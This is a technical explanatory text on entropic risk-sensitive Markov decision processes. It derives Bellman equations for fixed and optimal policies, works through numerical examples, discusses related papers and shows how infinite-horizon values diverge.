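In d, both options gain the same w, and the comparison between 0.5 and 0.114 stays as it was. The reward already earned drops out of the decision. Combining this rule with the tower property gives

ρ_β[c(Y) + X] = ρ_β[c(Y) + ρ_β[X | Y]],

which Dowson and colleagues prove directly for a pair of successive costs. On the right-hand side, a single number in each state, ρ_β[X | Y], stands in for everything that happens afterwards. A utility that is neither linear nor exponential provides the tower property without the rule for constants, and CVaR provides the rule for constants without the tower property. Among monotone measures that depend only on the distribution of the outcome, the entropic family is essentially alone in having both, by a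 theorem of Kupper and Schachermayer.

Marthe and colleagues reach the same requirements by studying backward induction. They prove that it can optimise an objective only if two operations leave the objective's rankings unchanged. The first is adding the same constant to both options, which can change the logarithmic agent's ranking. The second is mixing both options with the same third one in the same proportions. In the tree, each option in d is mixed with an equal chance of a sure 2, which reverses the ranking under CVaR.

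The agent also needs monotonicity to choose well, and mean minus variance lacks it. Suppose the agent scores outcomes by the mean minus half the variance, first within each state and then for the resulting pair of values. This criterion is recursive by construction, and adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the score. Let d pay 0.5, and let u offer a choice between 2 and 10. An agent in u takes the 10. At the start, however, the pair (10, 0.5) has mean 5.25 and variance 22.56, for a score of −6.03, while the pair (2, 0.5) scores 0.969. Choosing the best action in each state produces the worse plan because raising the value of u from 2 to 10 increases half the variance by more than it increases the mean.

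Plain monotonicity guarantees that the plan built from the best action in each state is optimal, but other plans may tie with it. Take the worst-case criterion, which scores a plan by its lowest possible return and also has the tower property. Suppose the return is 0.5 in state d, and the agent can choose a return of 2 or 3 in state u. The worst case is 0.5 either way, so a plan that chooses 2 counts as optimal at the start, although no agent in u would choose 2 over 3. *Risk averse stochastic programming* (2018) shows how such plans arise when a measure is monotone but not strictly monotone, meaning that an improvement in some states may leave the score unchanged. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) gives a similar example and notes that the problem disappears if the optimal plan is unique or the measure is strictly monotone.

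The entropic measure is strictly monotone at every finite β, since any gain with positive probability changes the average of exp(βX). Every optimal plan is therefore also optimal in each state that the agent can reach. At β = −1, moving from 2 to 3 in u raises the value at the start from 0.992 to 1.114. This increase becomes very small with strong risk aversion. At β = −10 it is about 0.00000003, and a program that treats such small differences as ties could choose the 2.

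## Bellman equations for a fixed policy

Because the entropic certainty equivalent satisfies the tower property and the rule for constants, the derivation of the classical Bellman equation applies to it almost line by line. The new recursion replaces every mean with a certainty equivalent, including the means over the agent's random choices and over random rewards, which are easy to miss.

Take a process with T steps and no discounting. The return from step t is then a plain total, Gₜ = Rₜ + Gₜ₊₁, and the return after the last step is 0. Fix a Markov policy π, and for now let the reward r(s, a) be a known number. The two value functions keep their classical definitions, with ρ_β in place of the expectation:

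Vₜ(s) = ρ_β[Gₜ | Sₜ = s] = (1/β) log E[exp(βGₜ) | Sₜ = s],

Qₜ(s, a) = ρ_β[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a] = (1/β) log E[exp(βGₜ) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) start from the same definitions, with the same sign for β, in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. They consider only deterministic policies and rewards.

### From the return to the recursion

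Substituting the regrouped return into the definition of the action value gives

Qₜ(s, a) = ρ_β[r(s, a) + Gₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

The rule for constants takes out the reward, which is a fixed number once the state and action are known:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + ρ_β[Gₜ₊₁ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write this step out in exponentials: the factor exp(β r(s, a)) leaves the expectation, and the logarithm turns it back into r(s, a). The tower property then evaluates the remaining return in two stages, with the next state as the information that arrives in between:

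Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + ρ_β[ ρ_β[Gₜ₊₁ | Sₜ₊₁, Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a] | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

By the Markov property, the inner certainty equivalent depends only on the next state, so it equals Vₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁). Writing the outer one as a sum over next states s′ gives the Bellman equation for the action value:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)).

Without discounting, there is no factor to pull out of the measure.

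Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, reach the same result by tracking the full distribution of the return. After action a, the distribution of Gₜ₊₁ is a mixture of the return distributions of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The mean of exp(βGₜ₊₁) is therefore the average of exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)) under the same weights. Next states with the same certainty equivalent Vₜ₊₁(s′) are interchangeable in this average, even if their return distributions differ.

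A static objective applies ρ_β once to the whole return, while a nested objective applies it at every step to the value of what follows. The derivation started from the static objective and arrived at the nested one, so the two give the same values here. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the two equations coincide in the undiscounted case. They differ once a discount factor is introduced.

### Randomised policies

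If the policy picks its action at random, the state value needs a second use of the tower property, this time with the action as the information that arrives:

Vₜ(s) = ρ_β[Qₜ(s, Aₜ) | Sₜ = s] = (1/β) log Σ π(a | s) exp(βQₜ(s, a)).

The state value is the certainty equivalent of the action values over the policy's random choice of action. In state d of the two-step tree, at β = −1, the safe option has an action value of 0.5 and the gamble has 0.114. For a policy that picks each with probability ½, the state value is −log(½ × 0.6065 + ½ × 0.8920) = 0.289. Computing the certainty equivalent directly from the return, which is 0.5 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼ and −0.5 with probability ¼, also gives 0.289.

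The classical equation would use the mean of the two action values, 0.307. Using this mean in the entropic recursion would overestimate the value for a risk-averse agent and underestimate it for a risk-seeking one. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the one-step error by 0.0186 here, and the actual error is 0.0185.

Granados and Pacheco give both equations for randomised policies but write V and Q without a step index. With a finite horizon, the values depend on how many steps remain, so their formulas hold only if the state includes the time.

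### Taking the mean on purpose

In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) deliberately use the mean over actions. They define the state value as Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) and apply the risk measure only to the transitions. Their setting is discounted and uses the opposite sign for β, but neither difference affects the comparison. Under the resulting objective, the agent is risk-averse about random transitions and risk-neutral about the randomness in its own policy.

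The errors can add up over many steps. Suppose a process has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy tosses a fair coin to choose between them at each of ten steps. The total has a mean of 5 and, at β = −1, a certainty equivalent of 3.80. The mixed recursion gives 5 because the transitions are not random. If a fair coin toss in the transitions decided each reward instead, the total would have the same distribution, but the mixed recursion would give 3.80. The mixed objective is therefore not law-invariant, meaning that it can give different values to returns with the same distribution. This is a serious defect for a designer who cares about the total, because a loss lowers the total by the same amount whether it comes from the policy's coin or from the environment.

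A second way of writing the entropic measure shows what the mixed objective gains in exchange. For negative β,

ρ_β[X] = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/|β|) KL(q ‖ p) },

where p is the true distribution, q is any other distribution on the same outcomes, and KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q/p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p. The value is what the agent can expect against an imaginary opponent who may change the probabilities but pays for each change. With the certainty equivalent over actions, the opponent may tamper with both the transitions and the policy's coin. In state d, the opponent raises the probability of the gamble from 0.5 to 0.595. Under the mixed objective, the opponent may change only the transitions, and the problem becomes one of planning for an uncertain environment, with a penalty that does not depend on the policy.

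Zhang and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that gradient ascent on the policy's probabilities, with exact gradients and enough exploration, converges to the best policy. They cite work showing that nested risk measures that also cover the policy's randomness may lack the property this proof relies on. A drawback of their approach, which they acknowledge, is that the value of a randomised policy is no longer a time-consistent risk measure of its total reward.

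The two objectives agree for every deterministic policy, because the mean and the certainty equivalent of a single number are both that number. They also agree for any randomised policy that mixes only actions of equal value. Their optimal values are also equal, because a deterministic policy is optimal under both. The optimal values can differ if the objective includes a bonus for keeping the policy random, as is common in reinforcement learning, because the best policy may then be randomised.

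*Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (Zhang, Chen and Huang, 2024) also uses the mean where its objective requires the certainty equivalent. The paper studies agents that receive only signals about the state, and the objective is the entropic certainty equivalent of the total reward. Its Bellman equation takes the mean of Q over the policy's actions, but the derivation in the appendix arrives at the certainty equivalent. The printed equation is correct only for deterministic policies. The error does not affect which policies the algorithm plays, because it always chooses an action with the highest estimated value, but using the equation to evaluate a randomised policy would give the wrong number.

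### Random rewards

Suppose now that the reward is random even when the state and action are known. If it is independent of the next state, given the state and action, then it is also independent of everything that follows, and the entropic measure adds over independent amounts:

Qₜ(s, a) = ρ_β[Rₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a] + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)).

Marthe and colleagues use this form in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. It replaces the mean reward in the classical equation with the reward's certainty equivalent. If the reward is the gamble between 2 and −0.5, using its mean at β = −1 would value ten independent plays at 7.5 instead of the correct 1.14.

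The split fails when the reward and the next state are correlated, as when a machine earns less in the same period in which it wears out. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and β = −1.

| Relation between reward and next state | Possible totals | Mean | Correct value | Value from the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
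| Both high or both low | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| One high, the other low | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.760 |

Evaluating the reward and the next state separately underestimates the risk to a risk-averse agent when low rewards tend to come with bad states, and overestimates it when high rewards tend to compensate for bad states. A risk-neutral agent can evaluate them separately because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the terms are dependent.

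The correct equation keeps the reward inside the exponential. Conditioning on the next state first, let

r̃(s, a, s′) = ρ_β[Rₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s′]

be the certainty equivalent of the reward among the runs that move to s′. Once s′ is known, the reward has no further bearing on the future, so the two add, and the tower property gives

Qₜ(s, a) = (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(β[r̃(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)]).

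Some papers write the equation in this form even when the reward doesn't depend on the next state. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), for example, has exp(β[r(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)]) under the sum. The two forms are equal in this case by the rule for constants, but the one with the reward inside the exponential is safer to program because it stays valid if someone later makes the reward depend on the next state.

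### The recursions side by side

Substituting one equation into the other leaves a recursion in V alone or in Q alone. For a fixed reward r(s, a), the state-value recursions are

risk-neutral: Vₜ(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

entropic: Vₜ(s) = (1/β) log Σ π(a | s) exp(β r(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)),

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The action-value recursions are

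risk-neutral: Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′),

entropic: Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) exp(βQₜ₊₁(s′, a′)),

with the policy's probabilities taken at step t + 1. In the entropic action-value recursion, the logarithm of the state-value step cancels against the exponential of the next one, so the next state and the next action act as a single random draw. Under the mixed objective nothing cancels, and the exponential applies to the mean of the next action values.

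Unlike the classical equations, the entropic equations are not linear in the next values. In the classical equation, a small increase in the value of one next state s′ raises the action value by p(s′ | s, a) times that increase, whatever the other states are worth. In the entropic equation, the weight is instead p(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)), divided by the sum of these products over all next states. A negative β shifts the weight towards low-value next states, and the shifted weights are the probabilities that the imaginary opponent would choose.

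### Computing the values

Backward evaluation starts at the end of the process and needs the transition probabilities and rewards:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. For t = T, T − 1, …, 1, compute Qₜ(s, a) from Vₜ₊₁ for every state and every action that the policy might take.
3. Before moving to the previous step, combine the action values into Vₜ(s) with the policy's probabilities.

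With S states and A actions, each step has at most S × A action values, and each of them sums over at most S next states. Evaluating a policy over T steps therefore takes on the order of T × S² × A operations, or T × S² if the policy is deterministic. This is the same as for expected values, apart from some exponentials and logarithms. A process with 100 states, 5 actions and 50 steps needs about 2.5 million multiplications. Methods that carry the full return distribution can need far more computation. Liang and Luo show that the computation for one of their distributional algorithms grows like S raised to the number of steps.

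Exponentials can exceed the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. At β = −1, if every next state is worth 800, standard double precision rounds exp(−800) to zero and the logarithm fails. The rule for constants provides the remedy. For negative β, subtract the lowest next-state value m from all of them before exponentiating and add it back afterwards:

(1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)) = m + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(β[Vₜ₊₁(s′) − m]).

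At least one exponent is then 0 and none is positive. For positive β, subtract the highest value instead.

As a small test, suppose the owner of the machine from the first section always keeps it when it is good and replaces it when it is worn, and there is no discounting.

| Steps left | State | Risk-neutral | β = −0.1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | worn | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
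| 2 | good | 1.25 | 1.222 | 0.992 |
| 2 | worn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | good | 1.875 | 1.854 | 1.716 |
| 3 | worn | 0.75 | 0.722 | 0.492 |

With three steps left and a good machine, the total is 1.5 with probability ¾ and 3 with probability ¼. Applying ρ_β to that distribution at β = −1 gives 1.716, as the recursion does. A worn machine with two steps left is worth 0.5 at every β because the owner is certain to pay 0.5 and then earn 1.

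### Small β

As β goes to 0, the entropic equations turn into the classical ones, a limit that Fei and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both note. For small β, exp(βV) is 1 + βV plus terms of order β², so

For small β, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βVₜ₊₁(s′)) = (1/β) log(1 + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) + …) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) + terms of order β.

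The same expansion turns the certainty equivalent over actions into the mean. Because Vₜ₊₁ itself depends on β, we use backward induction from the last step. If the values at step t + 1 tend to the classical ones as β → 0, so do those at step t. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and n steps remain, Hoeffding's lemma applied to the whole return shows that the entropic value is within |β|n²/8 of the expected return. With ten steps and β = −0.01, this bound is 0.125, and the return can be as large as 10.

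The coefficient of β is half the variance of the return, as in the expansion of ρ_β near β = 0, and the variance has a recursion of its own. Write mₜ for the classical values, and vₜ(s) and vₜ(s, a) for the variance of the return from a state and from a state and action. Putting Vₜ₊₁ = mₜ₊₁ + (β/2)vₜ₊₁ into the Bellman equation and collecting the terms in β/2 gives

vₜ(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′) + Var[mₜ₊₁(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a].

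This is the law of total variance. The total is the variance remaining after the next step, averaged over next states, plus the variance from not yet knowing which state comes next. For the good machine with three steps left, these two parts are 0.281 and 0.141. Adding −0.1 times half their sum to the mean of 1.875 gives 1.854, the value in the table.

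## Bellman equations for the optimal policy

To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the agent replaces the certainty equivalent over its own actions with a maximum and keeps the rest of the recursion. Take a process with T steps, no discounting and a known reward r(s, a). Set V⋆ₜ₊₁(s) = 0 for t = T, and then compute, for t = T, T − 1, …, 1,

Q⋆ₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βV⋆ₜ₊₁(s′)),

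V⋆ₜ(s) = max over a of Q⋆ₜ(s, a).

Substituting one line into the other leaves a recursion in V⋆ or Q⋆ alone:

V⋆ₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(βV⋆ₜ₊₁(s′)) },

Q⋆ₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(β max over a′ of Q⋆ₜ₊₁(s′, a′)).

Howard and Matheson already used value iteration in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* to optimise processes of finite duration that could vary over time. The greedy policy takes an action with the highest Q⋆ₜ(s, a) in each state s at each step t.

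The equations above define V⋆ₜ(s), but we still need to prove that it is the highest certainty equivalent any policy can achieve from state s at step t, and that the greedy policy achieves it.

### Proof against every policy

Let φ be any policy, possibly randomised, that may use the whole history h of states and actions up to the current state s. Let Uₜ(h) = ρ_β[Gₜ | h] be the certainty equivalent of the remaining return under φ. We claim that Uₜ(h) ≤ V⋆ₜ(s) for every history h that ends in s.

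After the last step both sides are 0. Suppose the claim holds at step t + 1, and let A be the action that φ picks and S′ the next state. Then

Uₜ(h) = ρ_β[ r(s, A) + ρ_β[Uₜ₊₁(h, A, S′) | A] ]

≤ ρ_β[ r(s, A) + ρ_β[V⋆ₜ₊₁(S′) | A] ]

= ρ_β[Q⋆ₜ(s, A)]

≤ max over a of Q⋆ₜ(s, a) = V⋆ₜ(s).

The first line uses the tower property and the rule for constants. The second uses the claim at step t + 1 and monotonicity. The third follows from the definition of Q⋆ and the Markov property, since the distribution of the next state depends on s and A but not on the rest of h. The last line holds because a certainty equivalent never exceeds the best possible outcome.

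Both inequalities become equalities for the greedy policy, because it achieves V⋆ₜ₊₁ in every next state, by the same induction, and always takes an action with the highest Q⋆. So a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the time does as well as any policy that can use the full history.

Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, prove the result first against randomised memoryless policies and then against history-dependent ones. They allow discounting and uncertain transition probabilities, and their theorem reduces to the one here when the discount factor is 1 and the probabilities are known. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a similar but more general theorem. Under its assumptions, if a summary of the history is enough to compute the values, a policy that is greedy given the summary is optimal among all history-dependent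 policies. For the entropic objective, the summary is the current state. Other utilities usually need a longer summary, and *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* handles general certainty equivalents by extending the state space.

### Moving the maximum inside

The step from one stage to the next rests on an exchange. For a given state and action,

max over φ of ρ_β[Vₜ₊₁(S′) under φ] = ρ_β[ max over φ of Vₜ₊₁(S′) under φ ].

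On the left, the agent picks one plan for the future and scores it. On the right, it picks the best plan for each next state separately and then scores the result. By monotonicity, the left side is at most the right. The two are equal because the agent sees the next state before it acts, so it can combine the best plans into a single policy. Mean minus variance is not monotone, so this argument fails for it. The argument also fails when the agent cannot tell two states apart, because it must then act the same way in both and cannot always combine the best plans.

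The reward already earned, w, adds the same amount to every option, as in state d of the tree, so it does not affect the choice either. On the exponential scale, w multiplies every option's score by the same positive number, exp(βw), which does not change the order of the options.

### Why randomising does not help

If the agent randomises over actions with probabilities π(a | s), the exponential of β times its value is the weighted average Σ π(a | s) exp(βQ⋆ₜ(s, a)). Maximising the value means maximising this average when β is positive and minimising it when β is negative. An average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged, so in both cases randomising cannot beat choosing an action with the highest Q⋆ₜ. It does equally well only if every action it might select ties for the highest Q⋆ₜ.

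In state d of the two-step tree, a risk-seeking agent does better by taking the gamble than by tossing a coin to choose between the gamble and the safe option, even though it likes spread. At β = 1, the gamble has value 1.386 and the safe option 0.5. A fair coin toss between them has value 1.038, which is more than the average of the two values, 0.943, but less than the value of the gamble.

For risk-averse agents, Hau and colleagues (2022) also conclude that randomising over actions does not help, using the imaginary opponent who is penalised for changing the probabilities. The opponent can always leave the probabilities alone, so the certainty equivalent of a random choice among actions is at most the mean of their values, which is at most the largest value. Hau and colleagues call the result surprising because many other risk-averse formulations need randomised policies. Su, Grand-Clément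 and Petrik (2024) say in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that most risk-averse models of discounted processes also require complex history-dependent policies.

### The sign trap

Programs often store exp(βQ) instead of Q because the sums are simpler. When β is negative, a higher Q gives a lower stored number. Under Fei and colleagues' greedy rule, the agent therefore takes the action with the largest exp(βQ) if β > 0 and the smallest if β < 0.

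In state d at β = −1, the stored values of E[exp(β × return)] are 0.607 for the safe option and 0.892 for the gamble. A program that picks the larger value gambles, which is the worse choice. Over a whole process, this mistake yields the policy with the lowest certainty equivalent, and it is easy to miss because every number the program computes looks reasonable. Maximising sign(β) × E[exp(β × return)] avoids it.

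The rule reverses again for costs. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* minimise the expected exponential of a parameter times the total cost. This is correct when the parameter is positive, but with a negative parameter it would select the policy with the highest entropic cost. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also uses costs and allows only positive parameters.

### The two-step tree again

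In state d, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an even chance of 2 or −0.5. Backward induction compares the two options in d, keeps the better one and then evaluates the start state.

| β | Gamble, in d | Safe option, in d | Plan to gamble, from the start | Plan to play safe, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.375 | 1.25 |
| −0.2 | 0.595 | 0.5 | 1.249 | 1.194 |
| −0.329 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.158 | 1.158 |
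| −0.5 | 0.382 | 0.5 | 1.032 | 1.113 |
| −1 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.992 |

With the expected-value recursion the agent gambles, and with the entropic recursion at β = −1 it plays safe. The choice flips where the gamble is worth exactly 0.5, that is, where

½(exp(2β) + exp(−0.5β)) = exp(0.5β).

Substituting y = exp(β/2) gives y⁵ − 2y² + 1 = 0, whose positive solutions are y = 1 and y = 0.848. The first corresponds to β = 0, where every exponential equals 1, so it is not a real tie. The second gives β = −0.329. The agent gambles when β is above this value and plays safe when β is below it. The expansion of ρ_β in the mean and variance, which ignores skewness, gives a threshold of −0.32.

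The flip occurs at the same β in d and at the start. This β does not depend on the reward from u or the probability of u, because neither enters the comparison in d.

### The optimal policies for every β

In their 2025 paper on planning, Marthe and colleagues state the principle of optimality, which is that there is a policy whose remaining part is optimal from every state at every step. This is generally false for other risk measures, as in the tree example, where the CVaR agent abandons its plan. Liang and Luo prove a related result, that the remaining part of any optimal policy is optimal in every state the agent reaches with positive probability. If it could be improved in such a state, the improvement would carry back step by step to the start, and the policy would not have been optimal.

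To avoid choosing β in advance, Marthe and colleagues compute the optimal policies for all negative β down to a chosen lower limit. They call the resulting list of policies, each with the values of β for which it is optimal, the optimality front. Two policies tie only when a sum of exponentials, with one term for each possible return, equals zero. A sum with n terms is zero at no more than n − 1 values of β, so the list is finite. In the tree, the front contains two policies, and the optimal policy changes at β = −0.329.

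The number of breakpoints could in principle grow exponentially with the number of states and steps, but it stayed small in their experiments. For random problems with a single decision, the average rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions went from 5 to 50. They also prove that in a randomly generated process, with probability 1, each breakpoint changes the action in only one state at one step.

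The search for breakpoints uses a bound on how far β can move before the best action can change. Suppose that at some β the best action leads the second best by ΔU, and that the outcomes span a range ΔR. The best action then stays best as long as β changes by less than |β|ΔU/ΔR, or by less than 8ΔU/ΔR² when starting from β = 0. The search moves β by this amount and repeats, switching to a fixed minimum step when the jumps become tiny.

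In state d the lead at β = 0 is 0.25 and the range is 2.5, so the first jump moves β to −0.32, close to the true breakpoint. With a minimum step of 0.001, the search finds the breakpoint in nine more steps. It takes 11 evaluations in total, compared with about 330 on a plain grid with the same spacing.

The full algorithm, DOLFIN, runs this search backwards through the process. Starting at the last step, it splits the range of β wherever the best action in some state changes, then treats each piece separately one step earlier. It also stores the full distribution of the return for each piece, so it can evaluate many values of β without repeating the recursion. Storing these distributions takes a lot of memory when the return can take very many values, and the authors suggest approximating them in that case.

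Breakpoints, the risk parameters at which the best policy changes, can be sensitive to the model. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives a discounted example with two policies in which the breakpoint approaches 0 as the discount factor approaches ½. At exactly ½, the two policies have the same mean and the breakpoint is about −3.49. A small error in the discount factor could therefore move the breakpoint substantially.

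### Using the front for other goals

A user may want to minimise the probability that the return is at or below a threshold. The best policy for this goal usually depends on the reward collected so far, which makes it computationally demanding to find. Chernoff's inequality bounds this probability by an exponential average, and for each β the entropic optimal policy minimises this bound. One can therefore search for the β with the lowest bound and use its policy. Marthe and colleagues call this proxy optimisation. Their own method computes the probability directly for every policy in the front and keeps the policy with the lowest. When the front is exact, the chosen policy is at least as good as the proxy's, because the front contains the proxy's policy.

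They tested both on a shop that holds at most 10 units of stock, faces random demand and places orders over 10 steps. The front contained 20 policies. The table gives the probability, in parts per million, that the return is at or below a given fraction of the best achievable mean.

| Method | 0.25 of the mean | 0.33 of the mean | 0.5 of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy in the front | 12.6 | 84 | 3,260 |
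| Proxy optimisation | 23.3 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Risk-neutral policy | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Threshold criterion applied afresh at each step | 1,540 | 8,370 | 1,000,000 |
| True optimum, with memory of past rewards | 0.63 | 8.2 | 785 |

At the lowest threshold, the front reduces the chance of a bad run by a factor of almost nine compared with the risk-neutral policy, but the true optimum's chance is 20 times lower than the front's. The shop's earnings vary at every step, so runs that reach the same state are often at very different distances from the threshold, and a policy without memory cannot respond to that difference. Applying the threshold criterion at every step is much worse than ignoring risk.

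The gains are smaller for conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst 5 per cent of returns. It is 32.54 for the front, 32.28 for proxy optimisation (here the method of Hau et al., 2023) and 31.45 for the risk-neutral policy.

Memory matters less when rewards are rare. In a second test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and random slips may push it over the edge. The best policy in the front fails to reach the goal 4.65 per cent of the time, the same as the true optimum, compared with 4.84 per cent for the risk-neutral policy. Under extreme risk aversion (β = −10), the agent in one corner of the grid stays away from the cliff and does not try to reach the goal.

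Positive values of β can also help find policies with a high expected return, and *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* uses them this way for teams of agents with limited memory. In its example, two agents each choose between two actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first, 6 if both choose the second, and −10 if they differ. Each starts by choosing the first with probability 0.9, and they take turns to improve their policies. A risk-neutral agent expects 0.8 from the first action and −8.4 from the second, so both agents settle on the first action and earn 2. At β = 1, the first action has an entropic value of 1.89 and the second 3.70, so the first agent switches, its partner follows, and they earn 6.

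The algorithm lowers β to 0 as it runs, so it ends by optimising the expected return. At each update, it also moves each policy only part of the way toward the best response to the partner's policy. That best response is deterministic, so agents that adopted it at once would stop visiting some states and could no longer improve their choices there.

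## The exponential form and infinite horizons without discounting

The entropic Bellman equation takes a logarithm at each step, and the next step cancels it with an exponential. A program can skip both by storing xₜ(s) = exp(βVₜ(s)), which is the average of exp(β × remaining return). For a fixed policy without discounting, the recursion becomes

xₜ(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp(β r(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) xₜ₊₁(s′),

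with x = 1 after the last step. If the policy is deterministic, this is exp(β r(s)) times the average of the next x. Rewards now multiply instead of adding, and the equation is linear in the next values. Taking (1/β) log x at the end recovers the certainty equivalent.

### The matrix form

Put the factors and the probabilities into one matrix,

M(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) exp(β r(s, a)).

With n steps left, the vector x is Mⁿ applied to a vector of ones. Suppose β = −1 and the machine's owner keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. The row of M for a good machine is then (0.184, 0.184), and the row for a worn one is (1.649, 0). Multiplying the vector of ones by M three times gives (0.180, 0.612). The negative logarithms are 1.716 and 0.492, the same values as the ordinary recursion with three steps left.

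Ronald Howard and James Matheson used this matrix in 1972 in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. A reading note, *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), sets out their equations. Howard and Matheson derived the exponential utility from the rule for constants. Their risk parameter γ has the opposite sign to β, so their matrix entries are p exp(−γr). The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* use the same matrix for costs and call it the disutility matrix.

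When an agent chooses its actions, the optimality equation is a minimum of linear functions if β is negative and a maximum if β is positive. The exponential scale works poorly for very small β, because x approaches 1 for every policy and the differences between policies vanish. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, therefore exclude β = 0 and warn that setting β to 0 does not give the risk-neutral problem on this scale.

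In the linear recursion, exp(βr) takes the place of the classical discount factor, but it varies with the reward and can exceed 1, while the classical factor is constant and below 1. At β = −1, a reward of 1 multiplies everything that follows by 0.37, and a cost of 1 multiplies it by 2.72. For a risk-averse agent, every cost gives a factor above 1. This is harmless over a finite horizon, but over an infinite one the product of the factors can grow faster than the probability of a long run shrinks.

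### How an endless total breaks down

A process that costs 1 per step and ends with probability ½ after each step lasts two steps on average, so its mean return is −2. Let q = ½ exp(|β|). The recursion x = exp(|β|)(½x + ½) is then x = qx + q, and its solution is x = q/(1 − q) as long as q < 1, which requires |β| < log 2 ≈ 0.693.

| β | q | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| −0.1 | 0.553 | −2.11 |
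| −0.5 | 0.824 | −3.09 |
| −0.69 | 0.997 | −8.35 |
| −0.7 | 1.007 | −∞ |

A run of n steps has probability 2⁻ⁿ and weight exp(|β|n), so it contributes qⁿ to the average. The sum of these contributions is finite only if q is below 1. The same threshold appears with the imaginary opponent from the fixed-policy equations, who raises the chance of continuing from 0.5 to q. That chance is 0.824 at β = −0.5 and reaches 1 at β = −0.693, where the process would run forever.

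The value diverges slowly. At β = −0.7, it is −3.48 if we cut the process off after 10 steps, −7.12 after 100 steps, and −16.92 after 1,000. The probability that a run lasts more than 100 steps is below 10⁻³⁰, so the value of minus infinity comes entirely from runs too rare to observe in practice. Neither simulation nor a calculation with a moderate horizon would reveal the problem. The agent also cannot choose between plans whose values are minus infinity, because it ranks them as equal.

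For a cost c per step and a continuation probability p, the condition is |β| < log(1/p)/c. With c = 1 and p = 0.99, the mean total cost is 100 and |β| must stay below 0.01005. For long-lived processes of this kind, |β| must therefore be less than roughly one over the mean total cost, which severely limits how cautious the agent can be.

In risk-neutral planning, the expected total reward is finite in any finite process that is sure to end, but the expected product of multiplicative rewards can be infinite. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to transient states, which the process visits only finitely often. With additive rewards, a transient state contributes its reward times the expected number of visits, which is finite. The paper gives the example of a state that repeats with probability ½ and multiplies the running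 product by 3 at each visit. The process visits it twice on average, but the expected product is the sum of (3/2)ⁱ, which is infinite.

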